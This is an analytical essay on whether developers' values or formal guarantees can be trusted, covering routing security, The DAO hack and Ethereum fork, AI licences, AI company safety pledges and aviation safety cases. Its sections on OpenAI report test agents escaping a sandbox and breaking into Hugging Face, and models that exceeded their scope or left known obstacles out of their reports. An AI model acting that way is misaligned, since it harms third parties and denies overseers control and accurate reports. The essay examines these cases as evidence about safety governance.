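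A router also checks only two things against the record, the size of the address block and the last network on the announced path, which is supposed to be the home of the addresses. It doesn't check the rest of the path. Suppose a bank has signed a record naming its own network. If an attacker announces the bank's addresses as his own, the announcement will conflict with the record. But if he announces that he has a direct connection to the bank's network, the last network on the path is the right one, so the announcement matches the record and traffic may come to him anyway.

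Engineers have designed another kind of record, in which a network lists the providers it uses so that others can spot an implausible path. By the end of 2025 only 556 networks had one, up from 87 a year earlier, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). The older records named 52,661 networks. Stricter checking also makes honest mistakes more harmful. Kentik describes how a faulty record for North Korea's four address blocks led to an outage of the country's entire internet.

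### The code ran as written

Ethereum was meant to depend less on goodwill than routing does. It is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It can hold programs, called smart contracts, that control money. Its promoters promised that these programs would always run as written and that nobody could censor or tamper with them. The phrase "can't be evil" expressed a similar ambition.

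A smart contract called The DAO began collecting money on 30 April 2016. It was an investment fund with no managers, whose investors would vote on what to finance. According to an essay in Vice, it had raised more than $150 million by the end of May, and on 17 June an attacker drained 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth over $50 million.

The attacker had used a function that let investors withdraw their share into a new fund. The DAO paid the money out before it reduced the investor's balance. An investor with 10 ether could call the function, then call it again from inside the first call. The balance still showed 10 ether, so The DAO paid another 10. After 30 calls the investor would have 300. Every computer on the network ran the code correctly. Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the problem affected The DAO specifically and that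 Ethereum itself was "perfectly safe".

The attacker could not withdraw the money from the new fund for about 27 days, which left time to debate a response. One plan was for miners, the people whose computers add entries to the ledger, to refuse any transaction that moved the money. Outside researchers found that this would let anybody jam the network. Miners have to run a transaction to find out whether it moves the money, and they can't charge a fee for a transaction they leave out, so anyone could waste their computing time without paying. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the same weakness would affect any attempt by a majority of miners to exclude transactions based on what those transactions do.

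The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to the ledger itself. In *To fork or not to fork* (2016), Jeffrey Wilcke wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could make it. An online vote among ether holders would set the default in Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported that 87% voted in favour.

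On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could reclaim their money. The sum was larger than the theft because it included money that friendly hackers had taken out through the same flaw. Fortune (2016) describes them as working to steal it back. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that roughly 85% of miners followed the change. Others continued with the unaltered ledger, which became Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both ledgers.

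### Were they right to override it?

The essay in Vice defends intervention by comparing computer code with law. A judge can set aside the wording of a law when applying it blindly would defeat its purpose. Code covers only the cases its author thought of, and the more exact a rule is, the easier it is to exploit. Somebody therefore has to be able to step in when the code does something it wasn't intended to do. A blockchain has no central authority, so this duty belongs to the people who run it, and they can't escape responsibility by pointing to a program they have chosen to run. The essay adds that blockchain users have always had to trust developers and miners. It also argues that an unchangeable ledger was supposed to help people cooperate, but its defenders had come to treat it as an end in itself.

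Only some opponents thought the attacker was innocent. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, compares "code is law" to the law of gravity. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, but gravity is no defence in court if the piano kills somebody. Arvicco argues that transactions should likewise be final on the blockchain, and victims of theft should go to the ordinary courts. To judge transactions, the community would need rules, judges and appeals, which it doesn't have. Making one exception would be even worse, because people would ask why this theft deserved a rescue and others didn't, and courts may start demanding that developers reverse other transactions.

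Ethereum Classic's supporters added in a declaration of independence that the fork had broken the promise that attracted them to Ethereum. They also objected to the vote, which they considered unrepresentative and which organisers had first called unofficial. Todd complained in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* of pressure on opponents, including what looked to him like veiled threats.

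Arvicco asked good questions about due process, and Ethereum's leaders had no answers beyond a hurried vote. But his alternative was weak in practice, because a court would have had to identify an unknown attacker and then recover the money from him. The fork gave thousands of people their money back. It also showed that users and miners had always been able to rewrite the ledger if enough of them agreed.

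Ethereum Classic's principles forbid anyone to reverse a transaction "for any reason", but people still have to run software that obeys this rule and refuse software that doesn't. Myers, in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, argues that as a norm, "code is law" contradicts itself once people have to implement it. That may be too strong, since people can sincerely commit to leaving a ledger alone, but the commitment is theirs and not a property of the code. The dispute that created Ethereum Classic was between two groups with different values, rather than between values and code, and each group left with its own copy of the ledger.

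The split also made the smaller copy less safe. On a blockchain of this kind, anybody with more than half the computing power can rewrite recent entries and spend the same coins twice. If miners' numbers reflected their computing power, a newcomer with a sixth of the original total could overpower the 15% who stayed behind, whereas before the fork an attacker would have needed more than half. Ethereum Classic has suffered several such attacks. Its supporters' commitment to their principles didn't prevent them, because the blockchain's security depended on how much computing power its miners had.

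### Licences for open AI models

Rewriting Ethereum's ledger required most miners to agree, but anyone can download an open AI model's parameters and change their copy without asking. Some developers try to pass on their values through a responsible-use licence, which lets people use and modify the model but forbids certain uses. It might rule out military applications or require users to prevent the model from spreading misinformation. These licences commonly require anyone who builds the model into an application to pass on the same terms. They are stronger than voluntary commitments because a court could enforce them, but the developer has to discover a breach and decide it is worth suing over.

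Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied how often licence terms get lost. They collected licence information for about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. For 9,112 popular models, they searched GitHub for programs that mentioned the model by name, then checked that the code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found 136,375 such projects and compared each project's licence with the model's.

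The researchers judged that 128,568 (35.5%) of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the terms of the model's licence. In 85% of these, the model had an AI-specific licence with use restrictions and the application had an ordinary permissive one, which lets people do almost anything. Applications kept the AI-specific type of licence only 0.4% of the time.

| Type of licence on the model | Share of applications that kept it |
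|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (modified versions must stay open on the same terms) | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a milder form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| AI-specific, with use restrictions | 0.4% |

Only 20.7% of non-commercial datasets led to models with a non-commercial licence, and 6.7% of applications built on such models kept the restriction. If the two steps were independent, the restriction would survive from dataset to application about 1.4% of the time.

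The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a breach. When Jewitt and colleagues applied rules based on the European Commission's licensing tool, the figure was 3.2%, and rules from earlier research gave 1.1%. They argue, plausibly, that these older rules miss the special terms in AI licences. But their own method reports a breach whenever its software fails to recognise a licence text that is there. Many of the programs probably download the model from Hugging Face each time they are installed and never distribute it themselves, so a lawyer could dispute whether they have a duty to pass the terms on. Leaving out a clause about weapons also rarely means that someone is building them.

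Jewitt and colleagues think most of the trouble comes from convenience and from developers who treat a model like any other free software. In 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, the developer could have fixed the problem by choosing a different licence. The study therefore shows that the next person in the chain often won't learn what the original developer wanted, but it isn't evidence of widespread misuse. Copyleft disappears three times out of four, but it still survives much more often than the AI-specific licences, perhaps because open-source programmers have had decades to absorb it and many of them believe in it.

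Developers also put their values into a model directly, through safety training, but modified copies without that training are easy to find for most popular open models. This may not matter much for everyday harms, since most people will use the ordinary version. But when one person with one copy could cause the harm, safety depends on the least safe copy, and there is no limit on the number of copies.

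### Does a proof travel with the copy?

Formal guarantees have some trouble here too, because a proof applies to a particular version of a program. If somebody edits the seL4 kernel, the old proof no longer applies to the program they are running, though in well-organised software they may have to redo only the proofs of the parts they changed.

Proofs about neural networks are harder to reuse, since further training usually changes parameters throughout the network and may leave no part whose old proof still applies. Even one change can break a guarantee. Suppose somebody copies the two-unit network described earlier, whose output provably never exceeds 1.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, and doubles the output of the first unit, which passes on positive inputs. For an input of 1, the copy's output is 2, which is above the proven limit.

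A single proof can cover many copies. If the first unit's output is multiplied by *w*, the largest total is the greater of *w* and 1. The limit of 1.5 therefore holds for every copy in which *w* is at most 1.5, including copies that nobody has made yet. A developer could publish that range and tell users they may adjust the network within it, but anyone could still set *w* to 2, and the total could then exceed the limit.

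A proof doesn't stop anyone from making an unsafe copy, but it helps other people recognise one. A hospital that receives a modified model from a stranger can ask for a proof about that version and run the checker itself. It has no comparable way to check the stranger's claim to share the original developer's values. Signed routing records work similarly, protecting networks that compare them with routing announcements. A proof doesn't help when the person running the copy intends harm, because he won't ask for one and can remove any gatekeeper that requires it.

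The DAO's contract could have been checked against a short, clear specification, "No investor can withdraw more than her balance." Trying to prove it should have exposed the flaw before anyone lost money. On the day of the theft, Buterin invited people who were building formal verification tools to apply for grants. He also advised programmers to keep contracts below about $10 million until they had better tools or more experience. But a proof about a smart contract also assumes that the ledger will change only according to its rules, which depends on the miners' willingness to leave it alone. The hard fork moved money in a way that no contract had authorised, so even a flawless proof about a contract's balance would no longer have held.

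How well a guarantee survives copying also depends on what it covers. When two people use a properly encrypted messaging app, the secrecy of their messages depends on their own two phones, even if a thousand strangers are running altered versions of the app. But "Nobody will use this model to help make a weapon" is a claim about every copy, including those that people will alter in the future. Neither a proof about the released version nor the developer's good intentions can establish it. A developer who needs that claim to be true has to prevent copying by keeping the model's parameters private and well guarded.

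## Do safety values hold under competition?

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would guard their models' parameters. By the end of 2024, most of them had published no evidence that they were doing so.

Competition among these companies tests how far anyone can rely on a developer's values. The best-known American ones have all published safety policies, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. The lead can change within weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in mid-November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a prominent index. A company that holds a model back for safety reasons can therefore lose business quickly. This gives it more to gain by breaking a norm, so the norm is less likely to hold.

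### Scoring the promises

Three groups of researchers have tried to score the companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions about how much companies disclose, from their training data to the effects of their models after release. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade companies' safety practices from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

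| Study | Companies | Average | Range | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 53% | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | Not measured |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 | 41 out of 100 | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) | Down from 58 in 2024, on different questions |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | About 1.3 out of 4.3 | 0.33 (Mistral) to 2.66 (Anthropic) | Since winter 2025, four grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same |

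In the White House study, companies did worst on guarding their parameters, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but the company scores they describe average 17%.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three questions on this subject, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

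Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and pictures, but half of them had nothing to label because their models didn't generate either. Every company reported what its models could do, but those reports also serve as advertising. OpenAI had the best overall score, yet only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

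Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without their promises. The six best scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. As with the networks that joined MANRS, the more careful companies may have been more likely to join.

The sharp fall in the transparency index partly reflects changes in method. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the questions. That edition also added companies, including xAI, that scored badly. Much of the rise the year before also came from a change in method, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but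 in 2025 it did not.

Five large companies in the Forum ranked exactly in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses ranked much higher, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. Both findings are what we would expect if companies disclose only as much as they need to protect their reputations.

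### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

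Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

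Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but governments had come to prioritise growth and competitiveness. It doubted that one company could provide the safeguards that more advanced models would need, and cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

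PC Gamer summed up the company's reasoning as the view that pausing is pointless when everybody else carries on. A rough calculation suggests when that is true. Suppose four companies each create an independent 2% chance of a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

If one company pauses and the others carry on, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 5.9%. But the company's customers and researchers may move to its rivals, who then grow faster and take more risks. If this raises each rival's chance of causing a catastrophe above about 2.7%, the total is higher than if nobody had paused. The argument against pausing alone therefore depends on how much rivals would speed up and how careless they are. Any confident developer can make this argument, just as they can make Goertzel's case for hurrying.

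An agreement to pause together would avoid the problem. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support it. But they would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of them has offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. This would be another weakest-link problem, since a single refusal could stop the agreement.

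Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now decide based on arguments it finds reasonable. He also thinks admitting this was better than silently breaking the commitments later. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One complaint was of a "moving goalpost".

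Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders could learn much more about its models from this than from the old pledge. But they have less to hold the company to, because missing a goal doesn't break a promise the way training a model after pledging not to would.

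The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company introduced the stricter safeguards for relevant models, including software that blocks dangerous biological and chemical content, and it says the cost was reasonable. It gave up the pledge before reaching the levels at which compliance might have meant stopping work. Its leaders may have cared as much about safety in 2026 as in 2023. The commitment seems to have held while Anthropic could keep it without much difficulty, and a company that can rewrite its own policy can do so just when following it would start to harm the company.

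Anthropic also forfeited a Pentagon contract on principle. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. No incident forced it to refuse, and the government was pressing it to agree, so its values are the best explanation. But the principle was narrow. When a journalist later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

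### Complaints from inside OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team assigned to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the company's safety culture had come second to appealing products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

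OpenAI had made an unusually precise promise about computing power, with a number in it, but outsiders couldn't see how the company divided its computers. The dispute therefore still came down to one person's word, and leaders of research teams often want more computing power than they get.

Employees who left OpenAI also had a reason to keep quiet, because under their exit agreements they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. When journalists reported this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never enforced them. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. They pointed out that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover illegal conduct, and that many of the risks that worried them involved conduct that was still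 legal.

According to Kreps, a culture works partly because subordinates can judge whether their superiors are following its principles. An agreement that punishes criticism makes those judgements much less useful to outsiders. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence covers the same year, ranked OpenAI first. They gave companies credit for what they had published, but Leike's complaint was about who won arguments inside the company, which its publications rarely show.

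OpenAI has also changed its legal structure. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors but limited their returns. In October 2025 it removed that limit and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board.

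OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. In the filing for 2023, its mission was to build AI that "safely" benefits humanity, unconstrained by any need to earn a financial return. The filing for 2024 left out both "safely" and the clause about financial return. This is weaker evidence of a change in values than it seems, because the new wording is close to that of the charter OpenAI published in 2018. The change of structure matters more, but the need for money explains it better than a change in values does, since training advanced models costs far more than donors were likely to give.

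The law now partly protects OpenAI's original purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change in court, and they negotiated conditions before letting it go ahead. Delaware's attorney general secured a role for the non-profit's safety committee, which can order OpenAI to halt a release. How much authority the committee has in practice will depend on whether it learns of problems in time. OpenAI also has an internal safety advisory group, which its leaders can override. The Future of Life Institute still recommends removing that power.

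### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share models. OpenAI had not intended this. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg reporting, OpenAI later explained that the agents were running without its usual safeguards because it had meant to confine them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents got out through a software flaw and reached the internet.

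OpenAI had published principles for its models, and many of its employees would have objected if anyone had proposed attacking another company. But nobody proposed it, and the agents took the actions themselves. The staff's beliefs could affect those actions only through the models' training, the safeguards or the sandbox. The training did not prevent the intrusion, the usual safeguards were off, and the sandbox had a flaw. The intrusion is evidence that sincere values set no limit on what the company's system would do, not that OpenAI's values were insincere.

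Afterwards, OpenAI removed some of the connections that models could use to reach the internet but kept others for tasks such as logging and identity checks. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had AI agents attack its own research environments, and they found weaknesses in nearly all the connections it had kept. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

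OpenAI now trains these models without internet access, and says it will keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards. This approach relies less on the company's values and more on a technical limit, but it is far from a formal guarantee and applies only during training. Many customers will want the finished model because it can act on the internet.

### Why did OpenAI stop?

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

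An incident best explains when OpenAI stopped. It did so when it caught a model on the internet, and only after an earlier group of agents had attacked another company. If concern for safety alone had been enough, OpenAI could have searched its connections for flaws before either event. Legal exposure probably mattered too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and accessing other people's computers without permission is generally illegal, though it is unclear how the law treats an agent that nobody told to do it.

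But OpenAI had a choice about how to respond to the September problem. It said it had contained the problem, so it could have corrected the configuration and carried on. Instead, it stopped training, looked for more flaws and published some of what it found. Its values may explain that choice, although a company under so much scrutiny might have done the same to protect its reputation. Outsiders can't separate these motives. The 11-day pause also required a fairly small sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if stopping meant losing its position for a year.

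OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released no replacement for nearly two months, while its rivals kept improving their models.

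OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence from its 2026 decisions that a company can put safety ahead of competition. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The decision also came while OpenAI's training pause was still in force, when another incident would have been especially damaging. A dangerous model that customers loved would test a company's values harder, and GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been one.

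OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still be better than the one OpenAI shelved. But concerns about honest reporting were one reason for the delay, and on that measure the new model was worse than the one already on sale.

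### Self-policing and compulsory audits

In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Future of Life Institute's findings to mean that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The American government's next step was another voluntary commitment, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026.

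The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently, and a committee of the company's board will receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also accept that putting these steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

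After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suit each company's business and let the public verify compliance. The accord is more precise than its predecessor about who should check a company's work, and its signatories have since added deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed in December to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by that January date. Public verification is still the weak point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

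American companies are already subject to a strict system for auditing their accounts, and Anthropic had to prepare for it in order to list its shares.

| Question | White House accord | US law on listed companies' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an outside audit? | Nobody, though six companies have agreed to | Every listed company |
| Who sets the standards? | The companies, at regular meetings | Independent boards overseen by the government's securities regulator |
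| Who checks the auditors? | The accord names nobody | A public board inspects them |
| Who receives the auditor's findings? | A committee of the company's own board | Anyone who reads the annual report |
| What happens to a company that refuses or lies? | No legal penalty under the accord | Fines, and possible prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts |

A law that requires outside audits of AI developers, such as Illinois SB 315, means a company can't abandon the audit when a rival gets ahead. It also removes some of the competitive pressure, because every developer it covers has to bear the cost. California's SB 53 is milder. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it, but they can change the framework if they publish the new version and explain why.

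Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar voluntary policies. Anthropic says these policies informed the rules in California, New York and the European Union that now require developers to publish such frameworks. A norm that might not have survived competition can thus have a lasting effect if legislators adopt it in time.

Compulsory audits can fail when the company being audited chooses the auditor. Suppose an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing any one auditor's inspection. If the company can approach five auditors who judge independently and hire one who approves, the chance that at least one will pass the system is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. American law already required outside audits when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those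 accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting such consulting and creating the board that now inspects auditors.

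## Can a guarantee work without a culture behind it?

An auditor approved Enron's accounts, but its investors still lost their money. Safety certificates for machines have failed in the same way when the people signing them weren't trying to find faults, as in two aviation disasters. Neither aircraft had a machine-checked proof of the whole system, so these cases don't show that formal guarantees fail. But even with a proof, somebody has to choose the specification, question the assumptions and respond when one turns out to be false. In both cases, people did these jobs badly or not at all.

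### "Safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger had existed for about 17 years.

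BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage did disappear, but British and American investigators confirmed the main findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had blamed escaping fuel and the hot pipe.

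The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Military regulations had required one since 2002. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, includes a passage from the review saying that the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. It was finished in March 2005, 18 months before the fire.

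BAE Systems did most of the work. Haddon-Cave found that it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230. He also found that it had given its customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, the impression that the job was complete. The team didn't read the reports carefully and later rated the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

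Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. He thought the rupture should have served as a warning.

How much an approval tells an outsider depends on whether the reviewers would have refused it to an unsafe aircraft. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an aircraft has a fatal flaw. Reviewers always approve a sound aircraft, and they miss a flaw with probability *m*. Once they have approved the aircraft, the chance that it has a flaw is

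0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9).

If the reviewers miss one flaw in five, their approval lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. If they miss 95% of flaws, it lowers the chance only to about 9.5%, so the approval is almost worthless. Someone who sees only the signature can't tell which is the case.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, described a culture of "paper safety". Writers of military safety cases had set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The crews and engineers who worked on Nimrods every day had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. An inquiry into a fatal rail crash at Ladbroke Grove had already heard similar complaints, including that auditors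 followed paper trails and didn't check what was happening in practice.

He blamed structure, culture and procedure at the ministry, not indifference to safety, and called a coroner's remark about its "cavalier approach" unjustified. The ministry had been reorganising its support for aircraft while trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and people who cared about safety were busy meeting other targets.

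Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases", write them in-house and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

### An assumption about pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* explains that in each crash, faulty data from a single sensor made MCAS force the aircraft into repeated dives.

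Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise this kind of failure and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 another employee asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A congressional committee found that Boeing either dealt inadequately with its staff's concerns or dismissed them (summarised in AirInsight, 2020). According to the committee's report, Boeing also hid the existence of MCAS from pilots (quoted in Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and its Republicans called it partisan.

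An assumption about pilots can matter more than anything an engineer proves about the aircraft. Suppose the software acts on a false sensor reading once in 100,000 flights. If pilots fail to recover once in 10,000 such cases, there will be one crash in a billion flights. If they fail once in ten, there will be one crash in a million flights with the same sensor and software.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that as many as 15 more could follow over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came before it was ready. By then the regulator knew that the assumption had failed, so the failure to question it earlier was no longer the only problem.

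### What would a proof have changed?

A machine-checked proof would have prevented some of what went wrong with the Nimrod. A proof assistant rejects an argument with 40% of its steps missing, however tired or trusting the people involved are. It also shows anyone who runs it which steps are missing, so BAE Systems could hardly have given the impression that the work was complete.

A formal proof would have helped much less with MCAS. Engineers could have proved that the software pushed the nose down whenever the sensor reported too steep an angle, and on both flights that crashed, the software did roughly that. The proof would have been correct, but the specification was wrong because it didn't describe what people needed. A proof that covered the whole flight would have had to assume how fast pilots react, and the checker would have accepted either four seconds or ten.

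A proof does require its authors to state that assumption, and the test pilot could then have seen it and objected. But his objection would have mattered only if someone with authority had wanted to hear it.

### Contracts and trust

Management researchers have asked a similar question about companies, which is whether a detailed contract can replace trust between business partners or whether the two work better together. They can seem like substitutes, because partners who trust each other can spend less on lawyers, and a partner who insists on forty pages of penalties seems to expect betrayal.

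*Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) uses survey data on companies that bought information services from others. Managers with more customised contracts also relied more on trust and cooperation, and vice versa. Poppo and Zenger concluded that this combination helped the companies get better performance from the exchange. They attributed this to contracts making expectations clear and trust dealing with whatever the contracts left out.

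Two things can occur together without strengthening each other. Suppose a contract alone would improve a project by 2 points and trust alone by 3. If having both improves it by more than 5 points, they are complements in the stronger sense. If the gain is less than 5, they partly substitute for each other.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau, which combined 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations, supported the view that contracts and trust are complements. The two tended to occur together, and together they were associated with more satisfaction, better performance and less exploitation of one partner by another.

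The pattern has exceptions. Researchers have found that in outsourced business processes, trust can substitute for contract terms that spell out goals and activities. Larsen et al. argue in *Ambiguous adaptation* that a long contract and a close relationship can interfere with each other when something unexpected happens, because each gives the partners clear guidance and the two may conflict. If a supplier's factory floods, for example, the contract may call for a penalty even though the partners' relationship would favor giving the supplier more time.

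Most of this evidence comes from surveys taken at one time, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. Well-run companies may be good at both contracts and relationships. A contract is also much weaker than a proof, because the parties can break it and argue about it afterwards. The stakes are lower too, since a failed purchase of information services rarely kills anyone. Still, the research is evidence against the common fear that writing things down precisely must drive out trust.

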